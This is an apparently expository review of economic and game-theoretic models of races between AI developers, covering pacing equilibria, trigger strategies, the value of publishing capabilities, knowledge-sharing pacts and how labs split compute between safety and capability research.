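A company may also be able to get its rival to slow down by publicly promising to go slowly itself. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, reports that economists who modelled a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) found that if one company credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. In the table, such a promise works at a hazard of 1.2, where the best reply to a rival committed to pacing is to pace. At 0.7, the rival races and earns 0.455, while the company that made the promise gets 0.270, which is less than if it had raced. A promise to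 pace for as long as the rival does would work at 0.7, but the company can keep that promise only if it can see what the rival is doing.

### Threats that depend on the past

Game theorists usually explain cooperation between rivals with *trigger strategies*, in which each player cooperates until it sees another stop cooperating, then punishes. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, the punishment never ends. James Friedman proved in 1971 that such threats can sustain cooperation in indefinitely repeated games if the players are patient enough. Leitmann, Haurie and Tolwinski (1986), in *Cooperative equilibria in differential games*, studied similar threats in continuous time. Players in their games have memory, so each can carry out its threat as soon as the other breaks their agreement on how to control the system.

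Proposition 3 of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows when a grim trigger, here the threat of a permanent race, can sustain pacing. Permanent pacing that starts from a tie on the threshold is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if and only if each developer prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every level the threshold will reach. The two developers may have different profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, where α is now the smallest proportional gain in profit that either can make from a unit of its own capability.

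The limit on the hazard makes the threat credible. After a departure, a developer that slowed down would lose α in log profit for every unit of capability it gave up, and would avoid at most λ̄/(1 − g) in accumulated hazard, where λ̄ is the maximum hazard. If λ̄ is no more than (1 − g)α, slowing down is never worthwhile, so both developers would keep racing. If λ̄ is higher, racing need not be a credible punishment, because a leader on the threshold might prefer to pace.

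With exponential profits, the condition in Proposition 3 is the same as the lower cutoff in Theorem 1, so two developers cannot sustain permanent pacing at any lower hazard by remembering more of the past. This makes the case for observation stronger than it would be if restraint depended on punishing past behavior, since developers need to know only their current positions.

Below the lower cutoff, longer memories cannot support any other kind of restraint if the developers discount the future heavily enough (Theorem 2). If λₑ is below (1 − g)(α − β) and r + λₑ is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), then both developers race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold. Each developer can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing. Under the discounting condition, every other path gives the two of them less in total, so no agreement could make both willing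 to depart from racing.

In the running example, the right-hand side of the discounting condition is 5. A discount rate of 3 is too low to meet it, but a rate of 5 is enough at any positive hazard. The condition is there because patient developers might do better on unequal paths. If one develops while the other stands still, the first one's profit grows at α instead of α − β. The other's profit shrinks, but after about half a unit of time in the example, their combined profit is higher than if both had developed.

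Fudenberg and Koh use this in Proposition 2 to construct an equilibrium in which one developer races while the other waits, and then they swap. The construction applies to a constant hazard between the two cutoffs, with r + λ less than α. Any departure from the schedule sets off a permanent race. Both developers do better than they would by pacing. The condition r + λ < α means that a developer's profit grows during its own turn faster than discounting and the hazard reduce it, so a distant turn is worth waiting for.

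Taking turns can be worth much more than racing or pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 as before, but the discount rate lowered to 1.2 and the hazard set at 0.6, joint racing is worth 1.25 to each developer, pacing 1.43, and taking turns more than 5. The size of this gain depends heavily on the exponential profit function, under which the profit from a long enough turn exceeds any loss.

Turn-taking is also dangerous. In this example the turns lengthen, and each one leaves the developer who took it further above the threshold than the last. The accumulated hazard grows without limit, so disaster is certain eventually, whereas under pacing it never happens. The developers cooperate and accept the danger in exchange for higher profits, though everyone else would prefer that they paced. Developers that can observe and remember more may therefore reach agreements that benefit them but reduce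 safety.

The second part of Theorem 2 puts a ceiling on the probability of disaster by a given date, if r is greater than α, g is greater than 1/2, and the developers start from a tie on the threshold. A developer can always guarantee itself the racing payoff. It may be able to guarantee more by pausing, because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster, so the rival's concern for its own profits gives the pausing developer some protection. The rival can reason in the same way about a later pause of its own. Repeating the argument gives a minimum payoff that every subgame-perfect equilibrium must provide. Too much exposure to danger by the given date would leave the developers with less than this minimum, so no such equilibrium allows it.

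The ceiling is often uninformative, because it falls below the probability under perpetual racing only if the minimum payoff rises above the racing payoff. With g = 0.9, r = 3 and a constant hazard, this requires a hazard of at least about 14, although racing everywhere stops being a Markov perfect equilibrium at 0.2. Even at a hazard of 20, the ceiling is almost the same as the probability under racing. The theorem does establish that a high enough hazard rules out perpetual racing from a tie, which Theorem 1 left open, but it does little to limit the estimated risk at lower hazards.

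### What makes pacing easier

According to Proposition 1, pacing becomes easier to sustain, or at least no harder, when safety advances faster, when the hazard is higher at every distance above the threshold, and when developers are more patient.

Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous, because racers move past the threshold more slowly, but it also reduces the growth that pacing gives up. In the linear-risk example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.45, but the cutoffs fall proportionally more, from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Both equilibria existed before the change, but racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium after it. The reduction in forgone growth outweighs the reduction in danger because the hazard doesn't rise at an increasing rate with distance past the threshold. This argument would not apply if a small excess over the threshold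 were almost harmless and a large one nearly always fatal.

Patience matters only if the hazard changes with distance. With a constant hazard, a racer faces the full danger as soon as it crosses the threshold, so the cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate. In the linear-risk example, a race that starts on the threshold becomes more dangerous later, and impatient developers give those later dangers less weight. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 6 lowers the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 0.53, which is still just enough for pacing. At a discount rate of 7, the effective hazard is about 0.47, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium.

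Because a higher hazard can sustain pacing, making AI systems less dangerous at a given distance above the threshold can lead developers to race instead. Suppose that both developers are pacing under a constant hazard of 0.7, and a better emergency response cuts it to 0.3. They stop pacing and start racing, and although nobody was at risk before, the accumulated hazard now grows by 0.3 per unit of time. Safety work that raises the threshold doesn't have this drawback in the model.

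### How much depends on the simplifications

Fudenberg and Koh assume two developers. With more than two, every developer must agree to pace, because a single developer above the threshold endangers everybody. Suppose that four developers would all gain from pacing at a hazard of 0.7, but that a fifth developer's profit would grow at a rate of 1.5 instead of 1 under joint racing. With g = 1/2, the fifth prefers joint pacing only if the hazard is at least 0.75. It therefore races, and the others lose profit by pacing without avoiding any of the danger. The same would happen if one developer believed the hazard was 0.4 while the others believed it was 0.7.

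Even apart from this, there is some reason to expect more developers to mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents the model behind the UChicago News article, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, they put more of it into speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. But Fudenberg and Koh, in *Racing to Ruin*, describe this model as an extension of a static race, and static races do not include observation or coordination over time. The results show how strong the temptation to race becomes in a crowded market, but not whether firms that could watch each other would resist it.

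The assumption that safety improves on its own probably favours restraint. Researchers may need frontier models to learn how to make frontier models safe, in which case the threshold would rise more slowly if everyone held back. At a hazard of 0.7, joint pacing beats joint racing only if the threshold rises at a speed above 0.3. If pacing cut that speed from 0.5 to 0.2, pacing would be worth 0.357 and racing 0.370, and neither developer would want to wait. But if developers that held back moved some of their researchers to safety work, the threshold would rise faster and pacing would become more attractive.

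The assumption that developers can move at top speed for free has the opposite bias. Suppose that racing uses up 20 percent of a developer's profit and pacing 10 percent. Joint racing is then worth 0.8/(2 + λ) and joint pacing 0.36, so pacing becomes better at a hazard λ of about 0.22 instead of 0.5. Costs could also weaken the threat behind pacing if they made racing a worse response than pacing to a rival that starts racing. These costs do not, at least at a hazard of 0.7, where racing from a tie against a racing rival is still worth 0.296 and pacing only 0.243.

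Pauses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are reversible, so each developer has to keep watching the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is final, so a firm that has seen its rival stop knows it will not be overtaken. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm in this second model wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and their rationality is common knowledge, they stop somewhere between the point where a monopolist would stop and the point where a firm would stop if it wrongly assumed that its rival's technology would stay at its current level. Seeing the rival stop therefore limits the race in this model too, though the firms may still go further than a monopolist would.

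Between the cutoffs, pacing depends on each developer responding quickly if the other starts to race. If a developer can hide its internal models until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival starts to race, and a long enough delay makes it profitable to abandon pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, because the danger alone deters a developer from racing past a rival that keeps to the threshold.

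## The view that knowing a rival's capability helps or harms according to the gap

In the pacing equilibrium, a developer watches its rival's capability to see whether the rival has sped up. But knowing a rival's capability can matter even to a developer that cannot react to the rival's decisions. Suppose two developers each decide once how much safety testing to skip before launching a system. Neither can see the other's decision, but each may know how good the other's researchers and computers are. A developer that knows it is far ahead can test thoroughly with little risk of being overtaken, while one that knows its rival is just behind may skip tests it would otherwise have run.

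Information about capability can therefore have a different effect from information about actions. A developer might learn how capable its rival is from a leaked test score, and what the rival is doing from an inspector's report that the rival has halved its safety team. On this view, publishing capabilities makes a race safer when the developers are far apart in capability and more dangerous when they are close.

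### Skipping safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

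A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so a less skilled team can win by being reckless more often when µ is low than when it is high.

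If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose

s = µ/(en)

or full safety if this is more than 1. A small cut of ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The formula makes the gain equal to the loss.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

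s = c/(en − e + 1)

and if everyone's capability is public, the winner chooses

s = Δ/e

where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. Both formulas again stop at full safety.

An example with two teams shows where the last formula comes from. Their capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0, and their enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the follower would need a safety level below 0.2, so its AI would work less than 20 percent of the time. Losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the follower could win with a level just below 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. The size of its lead therefore limits how much safety the leader can choose.

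The table gives the probability of disaster for four pairs of teams, with the same enmity.

| Capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.1 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 60% | 0% |

When capabilities are private, the risk depends on how strong the winner is. A strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one gambles. When they are public, only the gap matters. For two teams, the formulas imply that publicity makes a given race more dangerous if the follower has more than 1/(1 + e) of the leader's capability, which is two thirds in the table. (This holds for leaders with a capability of up to 1 + e. Stronger leaders take no risks in private, so publicity makes the race more dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than e.)

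Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over the teams' possible capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give a probability of disaster of zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if all capabilities are public. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the corresponding probabilities are zero, 56 percent and 42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is always the safest case. Making private capabilities public raises the risk in the first example and lowers it in the second.

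The safest case, in which teams don't know even their own capability, is also the hardest to arrange. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that AI researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. A company that sells its models and tests them against its competitors' has a much better idea of where it stands, so the practical choice is usually between keeping capabilities private and making them public.

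When capabilities are private, adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on µ. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. At µ = 6, the same change lowers it from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Lower enmity always makes the race safer, because the same lead then allows more caution. Bova, Müller and Harack apply this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) to a pledge by all firms that the winner will donate part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the winner must give away half, and firms regard the donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.8 then has the same effect as one of 0.5, and a winner with a lead of 0.4 raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the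 pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

### How much a small lead decides

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the slightest advantage in score wins the race for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, leave room for luck. Two states compete, and state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

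where k is a state's score, its capability minus its safety. The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a score 0.2 higher than its rival's, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5, and 98 percent if m is 20.

A state gains less from cutting safety when luck matters more. Suppose both states know that they are level in capability. Their payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(me), where e is enmity, or full safety if this is more than 1. At an enmity of 0.9, they choose full safety if m is 2, but their safety falls to 0.44 if m is 5 and 0.22 if m is 10.

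Decisiveness has less effect when states know only their own capability, because the eventual winner is usually well ahead and a little more luck hardly changes its chance of winning or its choice of safety. As decisiveness falls, a close race with public information therefore becomes safer much faster than one with private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, private information becomes more dangerous than public information when m falls below 6.

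There is no general formula for the changeover, because the public case has no exact solution when luck plays a part. If the higher score always wins, the boundary follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. For two states with an enmity of up to about 0.62, public information is more dangerous than private information when

µ > [(1 + e)² + e²] / (3e)

(Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with a cube instead of the first square, which is inconsistent with the formulas it comes from.) At an enmity of 0.5, µ must be above 1.67. At higher enmities the boundary follows a different formula and continues to fall, to about 1.44 at 0.9 and to 1 at full enmity.

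A high µ favours secrecy because private races are dangerous only when both states are weak, and the chance of that falls with the square of µ. Public races are dangerous when the states are close in capability, and the chance of that falls only in proportion to µ. Publicity can therefore be the better choice even when decisiveness is high. At an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1, for example, publishing capabilities would lower the risk even if the higher score always won.

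Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily to finish first. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would be safer early in the race than near its end.

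Their other historical cases fit the model less closely. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues present this as a race that public information would have calmed. But the Americans were badly mistaken about their rival, whereas states in the model know how likely each level of rival capability is. The case therefore supports a different argument for openness, that it corrects overestimates of a rival.

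The model can also include disasters caused by the loser's carelessness, which might happen if both states tested their systems before either won. Each state then cuts safety further, because its caution partly benefits its rival. With an enmity of 0.9, µ = 1.44, no knowledge of capabilities and no luck, the risk of disaster is 20 percent if only the winner's safety matters and 56 percent if both states' safety matters equally. Two AI companies that both release products are closer to the second case.

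Both models are one-shot games. Chance assigns the capabilities, the players choose their safety levels once, simultaneously, and the race ends. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same result by gradually cutting safety in response to each other, but they do not model this process. Players in these models cannot build an early lead to discourage a rival, or hold back on condition that the rival does too. Comparing private with public capabilities therefore shows how knowing the gap affects the last decision before launch, but not how being watched affected the gap itself, so it is not a comparison between open-loop and Markov strategies.

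### When a laggard deploys too early

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states over many periods. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may gain a level at the end of a period. Both states can always see each other's level. In every period, each state decides whether to deploy the technology or wait to understand it better.

A state at level 1 can deploy only version 1, which is at the limit of its knowledge. A state at level 2 can deploy version 2, which is more likely to win, or version 1, which it understands better and can use more safely. An attempt to deploy may win the race, cause a disaster or do neither, in which case the race goes on. A state at level 3 can deploy without any risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

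Suppose a laggard at level 1 would have an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster by deploying and a 3 percent chance of winning. If it waits, it will almost certainly lose. At an enmity of 0.9, a disaster is only 0.1 worse for the laggard than losing, so the risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by 0.011. The chance of winning raises it by 0.027, so the laggard deploys. At an enmity of 0.6, the risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by 0.044 and the chance of winning raises it by 0.018, so it waits.

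If the laggard reached level 2, it could use the same version with, say, a 1 percent chance of disaster. Catching up would then make the race safer when enmity is 0.9, but more dangerous when enmity is 0.6, because a state that had been waiting would start to deploy. Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When using version 1 at level 2 is nearly safe, and subject to conditions on the other risks and the speed of learning, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie if and only if enmity multiplied by the chance that version 1 ends the race exceeds a threshold. If this product is no more than twice the risk of using version 1 at level 2, neither state deploys before level 3 and there is no danger.

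A close race can thus be the safer one, the reverse of what happens when the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn that they are close. In the one-shot models, capability adds to a team's score, so a rival that draws level leaves the leader no room for caution. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that catches up also learns to use the technology more safely. A laggard with almost no chance of winning is not dangerous either, since it gains too little by taking risks. The most dangerous rival is a laggard that hates to lose and has good enough technology to try to win.

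The same model shows how safety research can backfire through *risk compensation*, in which people use a technology more boldly because it has become safer. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and states at level 2 have a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster with version 1. Version 2 is riskier, but it fails without causing a disaster only 5 percent of the time. Two evenly matched states can both settle on version 1 as long as version 2's risk is above about 21 percent. The race then has about a 9 percent chance of ending in disaster.

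Now suppose researchers cut the risk of version 2 from 22 to 20 percent. Each state would switch to version 2 even if the other stayed with version 1, so both would deploy it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster would rise to about 21 percent. Researchers would have to cut version 2's risk to about 8 percent to make the race as safe as it was at the start. In the pacing model, too, a lower hazard could lead developers to start racing.

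This calculation assumes, as Stafford and colleagues do, that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. If each state expected the other to deploy version 2, both would also deploy it at a risk of 22 percent, and research that made it safer would then simply help. Research is also more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals may already be using the riskier version.

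Stafford and colleagues look only at Markov perfect equilibria, which rules out punishment for past deployments. In their model, competitors can always see each other's knowledge. The authors can therefore compare a gap in knowledge with a tie, but they do not test whether hiding the gap would make the race safer.

### Sharing knowledge in return for restraint

A leader may be able to persuade a laggard to stop racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact between two states pursuing a "transformative" AI. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and might be the transformative one. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

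Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If the laggard starts research or the leader stops sharing, both resume racing, either permanently or until one falls too far behind to continue. The strategies are therefore history-dependent.

Whether both states will keep the pact depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both keep it only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of overtaking to give up. With a gap of three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

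Agreement can be easier when losing the race does more harm. In the same example, losing lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never keep it, because it would have less to fear from a race. Some races don't need such a balance. When ordinary discoveries bring small enough benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out with or without a pact.

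Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays, the gap grows with each discovery until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing before then. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep the agreement.

Stafford and Trager compare their pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed a treaty without this exchange. States capable of building a bomb objected, and the final 1968 text included articles on sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Such a bargain can attract signatures, but how much the treaty restrained anyone is less clear.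 Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons. Alliances also gave many states a reason to go without nuclear weapons.

Information has a different role in this pact than in the one-shot models. The states use the size of the gap to decide whether an agreement is worth having, and they observe each other's actions to enforce it. Stafford and Trager argue that observation can therefore help in a race with many periods, where a state can punish a rival for breaking the agreement. They add that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know exactly how much safety to give up to win, which developers are unlikely to know while the path to transformative AI is unclear.

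The pact can survive some secrecy. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries, and the leader finds out only if the laggard causes an accident. The laggard may still keep the pact if transformative AI is far off or accidents are costly enough. In another extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader promises to share one at regular intervals. If the leader has a long run of bad luck, the gap closes and the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the race resumes even though neither state has broken the agreement.

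## How developers divide resources between safety and capability

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, safety improves at a fixed speed whatever the developers do. Real developers have to choose how to divide one budget of researchers and computers between making AI safer and making it more capable, so a developer that does more safety work may advance more slowly even if it doesn't intend to.

### One division for the whole race

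In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, each firm chooses once how to divide its resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, they all race at an expected loss. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk from AGI on arrival depends on which side of that critical number the number of firms falls.

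A made-up race with these ingredients shows why one number could govern both results. Each of n firms has resources R and spends a share x of them on speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of xR a year, and its AGI causes a disaster with probability x. The first firm to arrive wins a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every firm 1, whoever caused it. With a discount rate of r, firm 1's payoff is

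V₁ = [x₁(1 − x₁) − (x₁² + … + xₙ²)] / (r/R + x₁ + … + xₙ)

and in equilibrium every firm chooses the x that satisfies

1 − 4x = V

The left side is how much a little more speed adds to the firm's chance of the prize, minus the danger it adds. The right side is the value of still being in the race, which the firm gives up when it reaches AGI. At the critical number, V is zero, so x is one quarter. Each firm's expected payoff from the arrival of AGI, (1 − x)/n − x, is then zero only if n is 3. If the loss from a disaster were D times the prize, the critical number would be 2 + 1/D.

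The table assumes a discount rate of 5 percent and a fixed pool of resources that would produce AGI at a rate of 0.5 a year if all of it went into speed.

| Firms | Probability that AGI causes disaster | Each firm's expected payoff from AGI | Probability of disaster with twice the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.1% | 0.17 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 27.9% | −0.16 | 28.5% |

If one of the six firms withdrew and the other five carried on as before, its payoff would fall from −0.12 to −0.20, because it would still suffer from any disaster but would have no chance of the prize. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds a similar "suicide region" in a continuous-time race, where competition forces firms to invest as fast as they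 can even though they expect to lose money.

Extra resources bring AGI closer, so firms discount its consequences less. With two firms, those consequences are good on balance, so the race is worth more to each firm while it lasts, and each has less reason to end it quickly by cutting safety. With six firms, the consequences are bad, and more resources make the prospect of another firm reaching AGI first more threatening, so each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The effects in the table are small, but they show why a limit on computing power might make a concentrated industry less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

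Both firms in a two-firm race can gain if one commits to spending less on speed. If one firm bound itself to spend 19 percent instead of 22.1 percent, the other would go down to 21.4 percent. The first firm's payoff would rise from 0.116 to 0.119 and the second's to 0.143. A rule that held both firms to 10.8 percent would raise each firm's payoff to 0.176. Bueno de Mesquita argues in the Harris article that firms may support regulation because common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

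In the made-up race, the same shares would still be an equilibrium if firms could see each other and revise their shares at every moment, because nothing changes until AGI arrives. As in Reinganum's memoryless race, past spending has no lasting effect. A firm that had spent ten years on safety would be no safer than one that had just started, so the model cannot show whether safety work should come early or late.

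### Safety knowledge that lasts

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single lab that divides its *compute* (chips and the data centres and electricity that run them) among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge. The model runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

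In the notation of the two-developer race, the hazard rate is

λ = [h(A) + j(A) × dA/dt]e^(−X)

where A is capability, X is safety knowledge, h is state hazard and j is step hazard per unit of capability gained. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months. It therefore leaves the total step hazard unchanged if safety knowledge doesn't grow, and adds to the state hazard. Delay reduces danger only if the lab learns enough in the meantime.

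Gan takes the numbers from a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, with 50 percent of compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The group also judged that a regime of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut that probability to about 40 percent. Gan treats this regime as a one-year pause and infers from the reduction that a month of safety research at the usual share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this figure, and the results below depend on it.

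An early month of safety work protects more of what follows. Suppose the lab pauses capability research but keeps its usual safety share, then resumes the same path. The accumulated hazard saved by a short pause, per month, is

mH − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, H is the hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It falls over time and becomes negative after 15.9 months, when the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains to be reduced. Capability rises so quickly at the end that three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months.

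### Learning first and developing later

Gan uses this to design a policy called *learn-then-replay*. The lab first puts all its compute into safety research for a year. This is 20 times the usual share, but because returns diminish, it learns only 2.74 times as fast. The lab then reproduces the full-speed development path a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the lab has four times as much at each stage as it would have had without the wait. It can match the original pace of research with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and put the other 87.5 percent into safety.

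The policy must keep the hazard rate at or below 0.0492 a month and reach each level of capability no more than a year late. The year represents the time a rival would need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the limit. At the fitted productivity, a lab that put all its compute into safety would need 17.2 months to learn enough to bring this down to the limit, and it has 30 months. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as fitted, no policy could meet both requirements. Learn-then-replay meets them at 0.69 times the fitted productivity or more.

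Under the scenario's assumptions, learn-then-replay makes catastrophe much less likely than full speed does at either productivity. At a productivity of 0.69, the probability is 8 percent under learn-then-replay, and Gan's formulas imply about 88 percent at full speed. At the fitted productivity, the probabilities are 2 percent and 75 percent. Gan compares the 8 percent with the 75 percent, although those two figures assume different productivities.

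Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. At the fitted productivity, a version with a smaller loss to customers starts with seven and a half months of learning, then gives 21 percent of compute to capability, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Under this version, customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year service, and a risk of 8 percent remains.

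Learning first is less attractive if better models make better safety researchers, or if early methods stop working on later models. Gan tests a one-year pause that moves capability compute into safety, then returns to the usual safety share. In the basic scenario, starting the pause immediately is best and cuts the risk to 15 percent. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what the lab learned at the start is obsolete by then, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then gives a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for starting immediately. Either change alone moves the best start by about two months at most.

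The scenario also shows what a lab gives up by following a schedule. With fixed compute shares or planned pauses, a lab reaches each level of capability on the same date however much its safety research achieves. These schedules resemble an open-loop plan, except that they don't respond to anything in the lab's own work. A limit on the hazard rate works like a feedback rule, since the lab slows down if it has learned less than expected. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, such a rule delays some capability by 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, by 52 months. A scheduled delay of a year remains a year, but some schedules increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. One that puts 25 percent of compute into safety and 7.7 percent into capability raises that risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with each dangerous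 model.

### Taking safety compute from customers

A lab can do more safety research without slowing capability research if it takes the compute from customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares this with taking the compute from capability research, based on how much service customers lose. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each advance, but it also delays when the lab can turn its research computers over to customers. If customers could use those computers right away, the delay would lose them a lot of service, so the safety compute should come from their share. If the computers would be of little use to them, some of the safety compute should come from capability research.

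The scenario's probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, without any delay in capability, if customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the 18 months. The best schedule again puts more into safety early, relative to what customers receive. Economists who model existential risk over whole economies have found the opposite, that societies move resources towards safety as they grow richer. Gan attributes the difference partly to the assumption that learning depends on the share of compute used for safety research, not the amount. If the amount mattered, a lab with eight times as much compute at the end would have a reason to delay safety research.

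### Several labs with fixed shares

Neither of these single-lab models includes a rival that makes its own decisions. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan puts three labs in the same scenario. Each lab chooses a constant share of compute for capability research and keeps its safety effort fixed. The labs finish in 18 months when they race, but they would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff.

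At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. If a lab's only reasons to refuse were that it discounts the future and counts only its own share of the danger, it would refuse only if the month reduced the hazard by less than 0.0075. Fear of losing the commercial contest accounts for the difference. Gan set the strength of that contest so that racing labs would choose the assumed 50 percent research share. The model therefore measures how strong the fear would have to be to produce that share, but doesn't show that real labs feel it that strongly.

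Requiring labs to put a larger share of their compute into safety reduces risk much less than slowing the race. If every lab had to put in 25 percent, the risk under racing would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the common rule on speed would cut it to 4.1 percent. Gan applies this result to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six leading AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits. The accord may improve safety work, but it does not slow the race in the model because each lab can still choose its own pace.

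### What each kind of developer would count

No published study appears to model rivals' safety and capability investments over time as a differential game and compare their choices when they can and cannot observe the state of the race. Gan mentions a 2023 model by Jensen and colleagues in which racing developers split their compute between safety and performance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds the subgame-perfect equilibria of a game in which players invest in both, but that game is not differential. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a capability contest in the language of differential games, but it holds actions constant and claims no closed-loop equilibrium. The account below is therefore inferred from separate models and made-up examples, and is not an established result.

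Return to the race with two developers and a shared stock of safety knowledge X, and suppose that each unit of X scales down all hazard, as in Gan's model. An open-loop developer counts the return on capability as extra profit minus extra danger. The return on a small addition to safety knowledge, per unit, is

q(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−∫ₜᵘ (r + λ)dv) λ(u)V₁(u) du

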